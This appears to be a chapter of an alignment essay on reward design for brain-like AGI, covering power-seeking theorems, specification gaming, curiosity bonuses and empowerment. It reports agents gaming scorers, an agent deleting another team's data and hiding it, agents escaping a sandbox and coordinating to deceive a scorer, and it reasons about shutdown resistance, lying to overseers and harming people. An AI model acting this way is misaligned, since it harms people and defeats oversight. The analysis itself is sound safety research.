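Here V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the "stop" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, which is a different quantity from the 3/4 probability above.

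An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because for most reward functions it is a detour. Some ordinary caution also counts as seeking power in this sense. The theory suggests that a robot in a room with a vase will usually avoid smashing it right away, because that would permanently reduce the robot's options.

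### From random goals to trained agents

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes an optimal agent in a finite world that it can observe completely, and real learned agents are rarely optimal. They also count all reassignments of a reward function equally, although developers try to choose good ones. In the small example, a programmer could give "stop" the highest reward. They also say they don't formally understand when power-seeking agents would tend to take power away from others.

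The theorems about random rewards are less useful for a task reward, because people can read the reward and calculate what it favors. The bank-balance reward, for example, favors resisting being switched off. The theorems would be more useful for goals that nobody can read, such as those an agent learns in training.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved similar results without assuming optimality. Their results apply to any decision procedure that can be "retargeted", meaning roughly that changing its settings would make it pursue a different outcome. This includes every procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes.

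Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, then applied retargeting to learned goals. They considered every goal under which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, one of their examples, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training perfectly. An agent trained this way later ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran to the end of the level.

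Now suppose the agent is in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or reach any of n other states that it can return to repeatedly. If a learned goal makes shutdown the best choice, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than each of those n states, because the agent would collect their rewards repeatedly and the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any one of the n states makes avoiding shutdown the best choice. The swap changes nothing about training, so the altered goal fits the training just as well. Every goal that favors shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favor avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For n = 3, this is again 3/4.

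Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and every goal that fits the training is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- γ is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

An AGI that had left the laboratory for good would come close to satisfying the last of these. The weakest assumption is that all goals are equally likely. A brain-like agent's value function rates new situations by their resemblance to old ones, so some goals are far more likely than others. The proof doesn't show whether the true share is higher or lower than n/(n + 1). It could be higher if the agent has often seen its rewards end when someone switched it off, because V will then probably rate shutdown low. It could be lower if programmers rewarded the agent for shutting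 down during training.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) summarizes two philosophers' criticisms of the general claim. Thorstad argues that the theorems from reinforcement learning don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most goals but doesn't think power is one of them. He also warns that some definitions of "power" make the claim that power is useful true by definition and therefore uninteresting.

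Tarsney defends part of the claim. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and has random goals, meaning that no outcome is favored in advance and no goal is ruled out. If one option leaves open every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option expands the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. With a little idealization, this applies to survival, because a living agent can usually get the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing.

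But Tarsney proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options. Most real choices involve trade-offs. Money spent on a factory can't also buy a newspaper, and which of the two gives more power depends on what the owner wants. In such cases, knowing that power is generally useful doesn't help predict what an agent will do. Tarsney finds the theory more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If he is right, it gives little guidance about the weak early agents that developers could study, and more about very powerful agents, which developers would least want to learn about by experience.

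### A boat and some apples

Experiments show some of this behavior, though never all of it at once. In the best-known case of a task reward going wrong, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course instead of for progress toward the finish (*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, 2016). The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, timing its turns to hit the targets each time they came back, while crashing into other boats and repeatedly catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

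The boat's behavior is a clear case of specification gaming. It isn't evidence of power-seeking, because the agent learned by trial and error and had no plans beyond the lagoon. It shows only that the game's own score, which seemed a reasonable reward, failed as soon as an agent was good enough to find the lagoon.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents share a world. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects, and the apples grow back after a while. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a short time. Firing brings no reward and takes time that the agent could have spent collecting.

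The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but fired far more often when apples were scarce, because an agent that removes its rival has the apples to itself for a while. Agents with larger neural networks or higher discount factors also fired more. That fits the arithmetic above, since attacking lowers reward at first and raises it only later.

These agents learned aggression without being rewarded for it, because it helped them get apples and their reward ignored the other agent's interests. In a second game, Wolfpack, where hunters earned more by catching prey together, larger networks led to more cooperation. The agents in both games were equally indifferent to each other, and how much harm they did depended on which behavior earned more reward. This is the best experimental support here for Byrnes's central point, although the agents didn't plan ahead with a model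 of the world and the worst they could do was delay a rival.

### How often today's agents cheat

Language-model agents are far more capable than the boat, and people now give them long tasks with automatic checks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and the related Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

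Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it. The estimates are imprecise (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but the gap between the best and worst models is too large for that to explain.

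Faisal also describes a more serious case from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI agents escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This case is much closer to the bank-balance story than the boat is, because the agents broke through a barrier to improve a score.

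Models can cheat without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts cheating in tests where no prompt specifically called for it, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitoring program can miss cases. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which is effectively a task reward. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and no record of anyone else's work, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

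These systems differ from a brain-like AGI in ways that make the numbers hard to apply to one. They first learned to predict human text, and developers then trained them on tasks. They don't learn from a reward during Gray Swan's tests, so the tests measure habits from earlier training, which could come from either stage. An agent that copies a teammate's cheat may be doing what Byrnes calls imitation. If so, imitation is less of a safeguard than he suggests, because it depends on who is being imitated.

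The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's list are evidence against the idea that capable agents always cheat. They are consistent with Byrnes's claim that such agents are ruthless unless their programmers go out of their way to prevent it, because OpenAI and Anthropic have put a lot of effort into preventing it. The companies' methods may also depend on starting with a model of human text, which the developers of a machine that began with random connections and a task reward would not have.

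### Does the agent want the reward?

So far, the reward and what the agent wants have been treated as the same thing. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward is best understood as shaping an agent during training, when the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to reward. The agent won't necessarily come to care about reward.

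Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to deliver reward whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Because the robot is processing trash and cans while it works, the reward strengthens its habits about them. Later the robot understands what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason it would, because it has never pressed the button, so training has strengthened no tendency to do so, and the thought "this would reward me" doesn't especially motivate it.

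Turner was writing mainly about the deep reinforcement learning of the time, in which a network learns directly what to do. Krakovna and Kramar accept his warning that an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward, so they reason about every goal that fits the training. Byrnes also separates rewards from goals. In *Two subsystems* he treats an explicit goal such as getting out of debt as a product of innate drives and learned ideas.

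The objection is weaker against an agent that plans with a learned value function. In such an agent, value spreads backward from the reward, as it did from the ice cream to the sound of the truck. Suppose the robot can see the trainer's button, and γ is 0.9. The button press comes immediately before the reward, so its value settles at 1. Trash in the can comes one step earlier, so its value settles at 0.9. If the robot imagines pressing the button itself, its model predicts a state with a higher value than trash in the can. The robot therefore has a reason to press the button even though it has never done so.

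This reply is incomplete because V may have learned the value of "the trainer presses the button", which differs slightly from "I press the button", and the training doesn't determine which of them V will apply to the new case. If the robot can't see the button, V can't attach value to it, and the robot will probably want trash in cans, as Turner expects.

An agent that wants the thing rewarded, rather than the reward itself, can still be dangerous. A trading agent that wants a high bank balance has as much reason to avoid being switched off as one that wants reward. An agent that wants only reward may even be easier to live with, if it would be content with a harmless way of getting it that uses few resources, though it would still have a reason to protect its supply.

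Turner's view is a stronger objection to the claim that search ignores everything outside the written reward. If training strengthens whatever happened to precede reward, a trading agent that made its early money from satisfied customers might come to value satisfied customers. V would then be lower for plans that cheat them, so the agent would have something like an unprogrammed scruple against cheating.

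How long the scruple lasts depends on whether the agent ever acts against it. If the agent never commits fraud, nothing corrects V, just as people who never try a drug never learn how rewarding it is. If it commits one profitable fraud, the reward is higher than V predicted, and this positive prediction error raises V's rating of fraud. A brain-like AGI would keep learning while it worked, so it could lose the scruple this way at any time.

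## Curiosity and novelty bonuses

An agent learns nothing from a task reward until it receives some. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, started it in the room farthest from the goal, and gave it a reward of 1 for arriving. With this reward alone, the agent never reached the goal in any trial. Because r was 0 at every step, V had nothing to learn from, the prediction error δ stayed at about 0, and the agent had no basis for preferring one path to another. With a curiosity bonus added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

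Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI will need a curiosity drive at first, because its connections begin at random settings and inventing a solar cell takes far more lucky steps than crossing nine rooms. Its programmers could probably switch the drive off later. Suppose they reward the agent for better solar cells. Before it has made any, it has no value to spread to the steps that lead to them. Once it has, its best cells come after informative experiments, so value spreads backward from the cells to the experiments, and the agent no longer needs a separate bonus for learning.

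Some biological evidence supports an innate curiosity drive. According to *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, information can activate the brain's dopamine circuits without any outside reward, and various animals prefer novelty, though animals also fear new things.

### Five formulas

Programmers usually add the curiosity bonus i to the ordinary reward e, so the agent learns from r = e + i. There are many formulas for i, and a capable agent would want quite different things depending on which one programmers choose.

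The simplest bonus depends on a count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, then

i = β/√N(s),

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit brings 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. This works in a small grid. In a rich world an agent almost never sees exactly the same thing twice, so N stays at 1 and everything looks equally new. Researchers therefore use pseudo-counts, which also give credit for earlier visits to similar states.

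A prediction-error bonus pays the agent for being surprised. The agent takes an action a in state s, predicts what it will observe next, and receives the squared size of its mistake:

i = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖².

Here f is the agent's predictor and φ(s′) is some summary of the next observation. The choice of summary matters a lot. Burda and colleagues found that predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment they tested, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors.

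Random network distillation replaces the question "what happens next?" with an artificial one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used two neural networks. One, g, has random connections that never change, and turns each observation into a meaningless list of numbers. The other, ĝ, trains on the agent's experience to produce the same list. The bonus is their disagreement:

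i = ‖ĝ(s′) − g(s′)‖².

The disagreement is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits, the trained network's error on a given digit fell as it saw more examples of that digit.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, θ, and receives

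i = D(p(θ | old data and new observation) ‖ p(θ | old data)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. Take a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. The first flip brings 0.28 bits on average, and a flip after a hundred others brings about 0.007. Exact calculation is hopeless for a large model, so researchers often train several predictors and use the amount by which they disagree.

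Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's own predictions:

i = (error before the latest learning) − (error after it).

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 1991 he published a bonus that rewards prediction error, then turned the same year to rewarding improvement in prediction, because rewarding prediction error has a serious flaw when the world is partly random.

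### The pixel nobody can predict

Suppose a pixel on a screen is 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. An agent that starts by guessing 0.9 has an average squared error of ½(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41. As it learns, its guess moves toward 0.5 and its error falls to 0.25, the lowest possible. A prediction-error bonus therefore keeps averaging 0.25 per step forever, while the agent gets almost no bonus in a room it knows well. A learning-progress bonus adds up to 0.16 as the error falls from 0.41 to 0.25, then stops. An information-gain bonus also falls to zero, because the agent learns nothing new about the pixel from more flips.

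An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on random events that it can never learn to predict, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in very long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The problem also appeared in an ordinary game with no television. The simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. As a result, an agent with a prediction-error bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms.

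Random network distillation was supposed to avoid this, since the fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it with a television that the agent carried and could watch at any time, and the bonus was highest in front of the television, probably because every picture of static is new. A screen of only 100 black-and-white pixels can show about 10³⁰ pictures, so static would also defeat a count bonus that treats each picture as a separate state.

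Another fix is to reduce the bonus by the amount of noise the agent expects. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the agent learns to predict both an outcome and how random it is. For the pixel, it would learn a variance of 0.25, and with full subtraction the bonus would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

In 2018 rewarding learning progress was the natural way to keep curious agents from being drawn to noise, but learning progress was hard to compute at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a version that works on large observations. It estimates the error expected from the agent's previous predictor and subtracts the current predictor's error. In tests on noisy digit images, a three-dimensional maze and noisy Atari games, older bonuses got worse as randomness increased, and this one outperformed them with or without noise. These tests were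 all simulated, but builders who want a curiosity drive that ignores noise can now use an existing method.

### Games without a score

The two 2018 studies are the classic evidence that curiosity can replace or supplement a task reward. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments on a prediction-error bonus alone, with no score or game-over signal. The better-performing version of these agents scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke.

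A curious agent can earn points in Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, without trying to score. The longer it keeps the ball in play, the more complicated and harder to predict the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, so it earns points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens largely because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. The real world isn't designed so that the most novel things are also what people want done.

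Random network distillation is an exploration bonus aimed at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent with the bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without a bonus, 400 for a prediction-error bonus, and 4,753 for the average human. Random network distillation was the first method to beat the average human at the game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

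The agent rarely finished the level, which has six doors and four single-use keys that each open any door. The last room is behind two of the doors, so the agent has to leave two of the easier ones shut, giving up quick rewards for a distant one. On another game, Pitfall!, it earned nothing. These agents acted from trained habit, without considering where a plan would lead. The results show that curiosity gets a learner started, but they probably understate what a curious brain-like AGI could do, because it would plan.

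### What a powerful curious agent would want

No experiment has tested a highly capable agent driven mainly by curiosity, so what follows is theory, with some hints from the games.

With a prediction-error bonus, such an agent could get all the reward it wanted from a good source of random numbers. It would be useless to its builders and would have a reason to protect its electricity supply, but it might need little else. Rewarding learning progress instead fixes this noisy-TV problem, but it limits the total reward from any one subject to the agent's initial error about it. Once the agent has learned a subject, it has to find another. It would want telescopes, laboratories, data and above all computers, since computation alone can generate endless patterns to learn. Even the machine absorbed in Rule 110 in Byrnes's example would have a reason to take computers from their owners, because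 more computing power would let it explore further.

An agent can learn to stay alive even if its reward doesn't include survival. In "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning", dying only sent the agents back to the beginning of the game. They learned to avoid it because they had seen the beginning many times and could predict it well, so it gave them little curiosity reward. This experimental result is power-seeking in the mild sense of avoiding being stopped. A capable planner would have a stronger reason to avoid an off switch, because it would learn nothing after shutdown.

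Once the Montezuma agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations were rare in its experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so the bonus for them stayed high. The same preference would be dangerous in an agent running a chemical plant, because explosions are also rare.

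People would be among the more complicated things around, so such an agent would probably study them closely, but it would value them only for what it learned. Suppose it could learn 5 units about a town by watching it, or 6 by cutting off its water and watching. If V reflects only the bonus, it will cut off the water, even if it dislikes nobody. In the terms used so far, the agent is indifferent to people. It may be gentle when it would learn just as much that way, but it is ruthless when it would learn more by harming them.

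Such an agent could also cheat if the code counts improvements and ignores setbacks. If it could edit its own memory, it might forget what it knew about the random pixel and learn it again, collecting a reward of 0.16 each time. This specification gaming would defeat the purpose of curiosity, and the agent would still have the same interest in keeping its machinery running.

### Would it keep people because they are interesting?

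Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that curiosity would make AI safe for humanity. A 2017 interview with him in The Hindu is headlined *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. But on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs will be fascinated by life at first and lose interest once they understand it, as people do with other things. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that they would be interested mostly in one another, and "not so much in frogs and humans and ants". He found this reassuring too, because, he said, people don't set out to kill ants just for being less intelligent, and all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

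His account of boredom follows from his formula. Suppose watching people brings an agent 1 unit of learning on the first day, and the rate halves every year. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 per day, watching people is worth about 345 units in total. If the same land and energy could bring a steady 1 unit a day from other experiments, those experiments are worth 1,000. The agent might do both, since people take up little of the universe and human history may keep producing surprises. But the bonus wouldn't stop the agent from getting rid of people, even if it had no hostility toward them, once something else on the same site would teach it more.

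Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to know where humanity is going, and that a growing humanity is more interesting than Mars, which has "a bunch of rocks". He added that eliminating people would yield only a minuscule number of extra robots, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from people. He said these were probabilities, and that he didn't think people would stay in control of something vastly more intelligent.

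Musk was talking about a goal for xAI's language model, Grok, not a curiosity bonus in a brain-like AGI, but his argument could apply to either. Its best point is that keeping humanity around would take few resources, while destroying it would be irreversible. A patient agent might well hesitate to destroy its only example of a civilization that arose without it.

Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people also try to understand the universe, yet they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have created protected zones for them, and Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans. Patel also doubted that people would be as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection to the comparison with rocks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. An agent that maximizes interest will compare people with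 everything else it could make from the same resources. Musk had said that identical robots would be dull, but the agent could vary them.

The blogger adds that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is nowhere, and that there are other ways to make the universe easier to understand. This is a good objection to rewarding an agent for having understood everything. It is a weaker objection to rewarding learning progress, because a simpler world leaves less to learn.

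Even if Musk is right that the AI would preserve humanity, that doesn't determine how people would live. An AI that was curious about people but didn't care about their welfare might keep only a few thousand of them to study, and might start wars or famines to see how they turned out.

### A reward inside the head

Unlike a task reward, a curiosity bonus depends on what the agent already knows. The same flash of lightning gives a large bonus to an agent that has never seen lightning and almost none to one that has seen it a thousand times. A curious agent can also earn reward by working something out while it sits still. In Byrnes's terms, this makes curiosity one of the few non-behaviorist rewards in the standard literature.

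Byrnes thinks the human social drives are non-behaviorist, as curiosity is, but a builder who installed curiosity would not be halfway to sympathy. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes someone who realizes an hour later that a confusing remark from an important person was a compliment, and feels pleased at that moment. That pleasure depends on a thought about another person's opinion. Solving a puzzle also brings pleasure at the moment of insight, but a curiosity formula responds only to the size of an error or an improvement, regardless of whether the puzzle was about a crystal or a dying child.

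A reward that reads the agent's internal state is useful only if it picks out the right part. Curiosity requires a measure of the agent's prediction errors, which its predictor already produces. For sympathy, the code must find the agent's concept of someone else's feelings in a network that learned its own concepts. A commenter on *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper* wrote that computable versions of curiosity and of a drive for control (close to empowerment) look simple to specify, but knew of no realistic proposal for altruism in an AGI based on machine learning.

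Making reward depend on an agent's internal state does not make the agent honest. For example, an agent rewarded for learning would lie to its programmers to stop them from taking away its telescope.

### Confusion and honesty

In his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests one way that something like curiosity could help an AGI that also has social drives. The AGI would innately dislike feeling confused and delight in understanding. This is closer to a learning-progress bonus than to a prediction-error bonus, which rewards an agent for being confused. The delight is essential because an agent that only disliked wrong predictions could sit in a dark, silent room, where it would soon predict everything correctly.

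He says that the dislike of confusion wouldn't make an AGI safer by itself, because any agent with a goal will want to avoid confusion. He is more interested in its effect on pride. In his example, Bob innately loves wine, enjoys seeing other people talk about it with enthusiasm, and comes to admire them. Approval Reward, the pleasure of being thought well of, then makes Bob proud to be a wine connoisseur, because people he admires would approve. In the same way, an AGI that loves understanding might come to admire clear and honest explainers and take pride in being one.

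Byrnes prefers this route to having the AGI pick up values from a person it admires. That AGI could win the person's approval by *seeming* honest, and he thinks it would probably learn to do that before it learned to be honest, because the person reacts immediately to how it comes across. An AGI that was proud of being honest might keep telling the truth when its listener didn't want to hear it. He would like such an AGI to think about the dangers of superintelligence and discuss the options with people. He calls this his favorite plan, though he also says "I hate it and expect it to fail" and that his other ideas seem worse.

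Part of the evidence is his own temperament. He uses this idea to explain his scrupulous honesty and his urge to share whatever he has worked out, and he thinks many researchers who do good work in the field are similar. This is one person's introspection and his impression of some colleagues. He is also unsure of some of the mechanism, though he now leans toward thinking that it doesn't require a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which a very intelligent AGI would soon give up. He admits that the arrangement looks convoluted, and he doesn't know whether it would survive an AGI becoming far more powerful than the people it talks to.

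Programmers who didn't understand the social drives could write a reward for resolving confusion, perhaps with the 2025 version of learning progress. This could produce an AGI that valued the truth and shared it when sharing was useful. But the pride that might make it tell the truth at its own expense depends on Approval Reward, which they wouldn't know how to write.

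## Empowerment

Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to change the world, whether or not it ever uses that ability, whereas a curiosity bonus rewards it for learning about the world. Neither depends on a particular task, so a developer could use either one to start training a brain-like AGI before deciding what it should do.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment because designers had to write and adjust a new utility function for every case. They wanted one that would suit any combination of sensors and motors.

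### Counting what an agent can bring about

Empowerment is based on channel capacity, an idea from the theory of communication. A channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, such as a telephone line. Its capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can carry on average per use. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Empowerment treats the world as a channel, with the agent's actions as the signal sent and the state of the world afterward as the signal received. For a given set of actions, the capacity is highest when an observer could tell from the result exactly what the agent had done, and zero when every action leads to the same result.

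Suppose the agent is in state s and takes a sequence of T actions, A, which leads to the state S_T. Its empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_T | s), where I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first H is the uncertainty about the result before the agent's action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference, called mutual information, is how much of the uncertainty about the result the agent's action accounts for. The term p(A) is a rule for choosing actions at random, and the maximum selects the rule that makes the difference largest. The agent doesn't have to follow that rule, which is only used to measure what the agent could do.

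Suppose a robot on a grid has five actions, four moves and staying put. If nothing is random, the action determines the result, so the second H is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the robot can reach. In the open, it can reach 5 cells in one step, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so it can reach only 3 cells, or 1.58 bits. Locked in a one-cell room, it has 0 bits. In two steps, it can reach 13 cells from the open (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). The noisy television that traps a curious agent adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent's actions don't determine the picture.

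### The person with the key

If the one-cell room has an open door to a hall, the robot can reach two cells in one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Now suppose a person outside locks the door at random half the time, and the robot can't tell in advance whether it will open. The robot's empowerment is calculated using the rule that maximizes it, which is to try the door on 40% of steps. The robot then ends up in the hall 20% of the time, so the uncertainty about where it will be is 0.72 bits. The person's random locking accounts for 0.40 of those bits, because it adds 1 bit of uncertainty each time the robot tries the door. The remaining 0.32 bits are the robot's empowerment.

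If the robot takes the key and leaves the door open, its empowerment rises from 0.32 to 1. When empowerment is the reward, the robot gains 0.68 on every later step, or about 680 in total with γ = 0.999 per step. Talking the person into leaving, locking the person up and killing the person all give the same 680, so a robot with no other motives will choose whichever is most likely to work.

Controlling the person could increase empowerment even more. Suppose the state includes the person's position, and the person will go to any of four places on command. If the robot is in the open and can give an order while it moves, its five moves and four orders lead to 20 different outcomes, or 4.32 bits instead of 2.32. Each additional obedient person adds 2 bits. A person who wanders harmlessly and ignores the robot adds no empowerment.

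Switching the robot off takes away all its actions and leaves it with zero bits, so it has as much reason to resist as an agent with a task reward. But an agent with a task eventually gives up some of its options to complete it, as a trader spends money on stock. An agent rewarded only for empowerment has no other goal to give up options for, so it has a reason to keep accumulating them. It is power-seeking by design and indifferent to people, and it will be ruthless whenever harm would give it more bits. The evidence for this is arithmetic on a toy example, since no experiment has put a capable agent with this reward among people.

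Maximizing empowerment could also make an agent less responsive to people. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) summarizes a talk in which Abel defined plasticity, the counterpart of empowerment, which measures how much an agent's observations influence the agent. He proved that no agent can maximize both. People's instructions and objections reach an agent as observations, so an agent that maximized its empowerment would have to give up some of its capacity to respond to them. The theorem concerns maximums, though, and an ordinary agent might lose very little.

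### Why a developer might choose it

Like a curiosity bonus, empowerment gives an agent something to learn from before it has succeeded at anything. A robot in a corner gets a higher reward as soon as it steps away from the wall. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) lists behaviors that simple agents have learned from approximations of this reward alone. In grid worlds, they moved to the centers of rooms and mazes, used keys, blocked lava, escaped predators and pushed blocks out of the way. In richer simulations, they learned to run, hop, flip and open doors. These results would look like progress to a developer, but none of the environments contained a person whom the agent could harm.

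An untrained agent can't predict what its actions will do, so it can't tell which states would give it control. Cannell therefore expects an AGI to begin by learning how its own body works and exploring its surroundings, and he sees curiosity as a means to empowerment. A developer who rewarded only empowerment would probably still get a curious agent.

The exact formula has a loophole. Klyubin and his colleagues measured the agent's influence on its own later sensor readings, and Cannell points out that in a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would nearly maximize that. In a three-dimensional world, a mirror would do much the same. His remedy is to measure influence on the state of the world, as the formula above does, but the loophole remains if the locked one-cell room has a screen that records every command the robot gives. Ten commands, each chosen from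 five actions, can leave 5¹⁰ different records, or about 9.8 million. That is 23.2 bits, the most that ten such commands can produce anywhere, and the robot gets it without leaving its cell. Developers who noticed this would probably count only the results they cared about, such as the positions of the robot and of nearby objects. That would close the loophole, but the robot would again have a reason to take the key.

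The formula also counts actions that the agent could never think of. For example, some sequence of keystrokes would give any person control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so, as Cannell notes, the formula treats everyone as already controlling that money. He thinks a good estimate should consider only what the agent is likely to be able to do.

Even without these problems, empowerment is hard to compute. The robot has 9.8 million possible sequences of ten actions and about 95 trillion of twenty. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, explain that the standard exact algorithm does not scale to large worlds or long horizons. To get an estimate fast enough to use while a person played a game, they simulated ten random action sequences from each state and measured how widely the end points varied. This method assumes that the world is equally noisy everywhere. If some places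 are noisier, their extra random variation is counted as control, and the noisy television could become attractive again.

### Is it a basic human drive?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has argued in discussions with Byrnes that drives for empowerment and curiosity are the simplest human drives and are nearly essential for an AGI. He reasons that the real world seldom has a points system like a video game's, while control over the future helps with nearly any distant goal. He thinks this explains why people want money and status, enjoy most video games, and fear death. In his view, nobody is born with a concept of death, but anyone who wants options recognizes it as a terrible outcome once they understand it. He makes exceptions for sex and for the mechanisms behind love and altruism.

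Byrnes thinks people want fun and status for their own sake. Genes for those wants may have spread because status tends to bring options, but he says that people and animals act out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that this will give them more control. He also sees no need to put empowerment in an AGI's reward function, because a curious agent that can plan will work out that control is useful. If he is right, developers who left empowerment out would still get an agent that sought power as a means to other goals.

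The psychological evidence is mixed. Cannell cites work in which empowerment and related measures explained people's gameplay better than the games' own scores did. But in his discussions with Byrnes, he acknowledged that information gain and the variety of what a player sees fit some data from Atari games and Minecraft better than empowerment did. He added that this result might depend on how the researchers approximated empowerment.

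Cannell and Byrnes agree about the danger. In a 2026 reply to Byrnes, Cannell wrote that a drive for self-empowerment "by itself just results in sociopathic dangerous AGI". He compared this with a problem in evolution, where animals with only this drive would control their surroundings and try to live forever, but would never care to reproduce.

### Rewarding the AI for people's power

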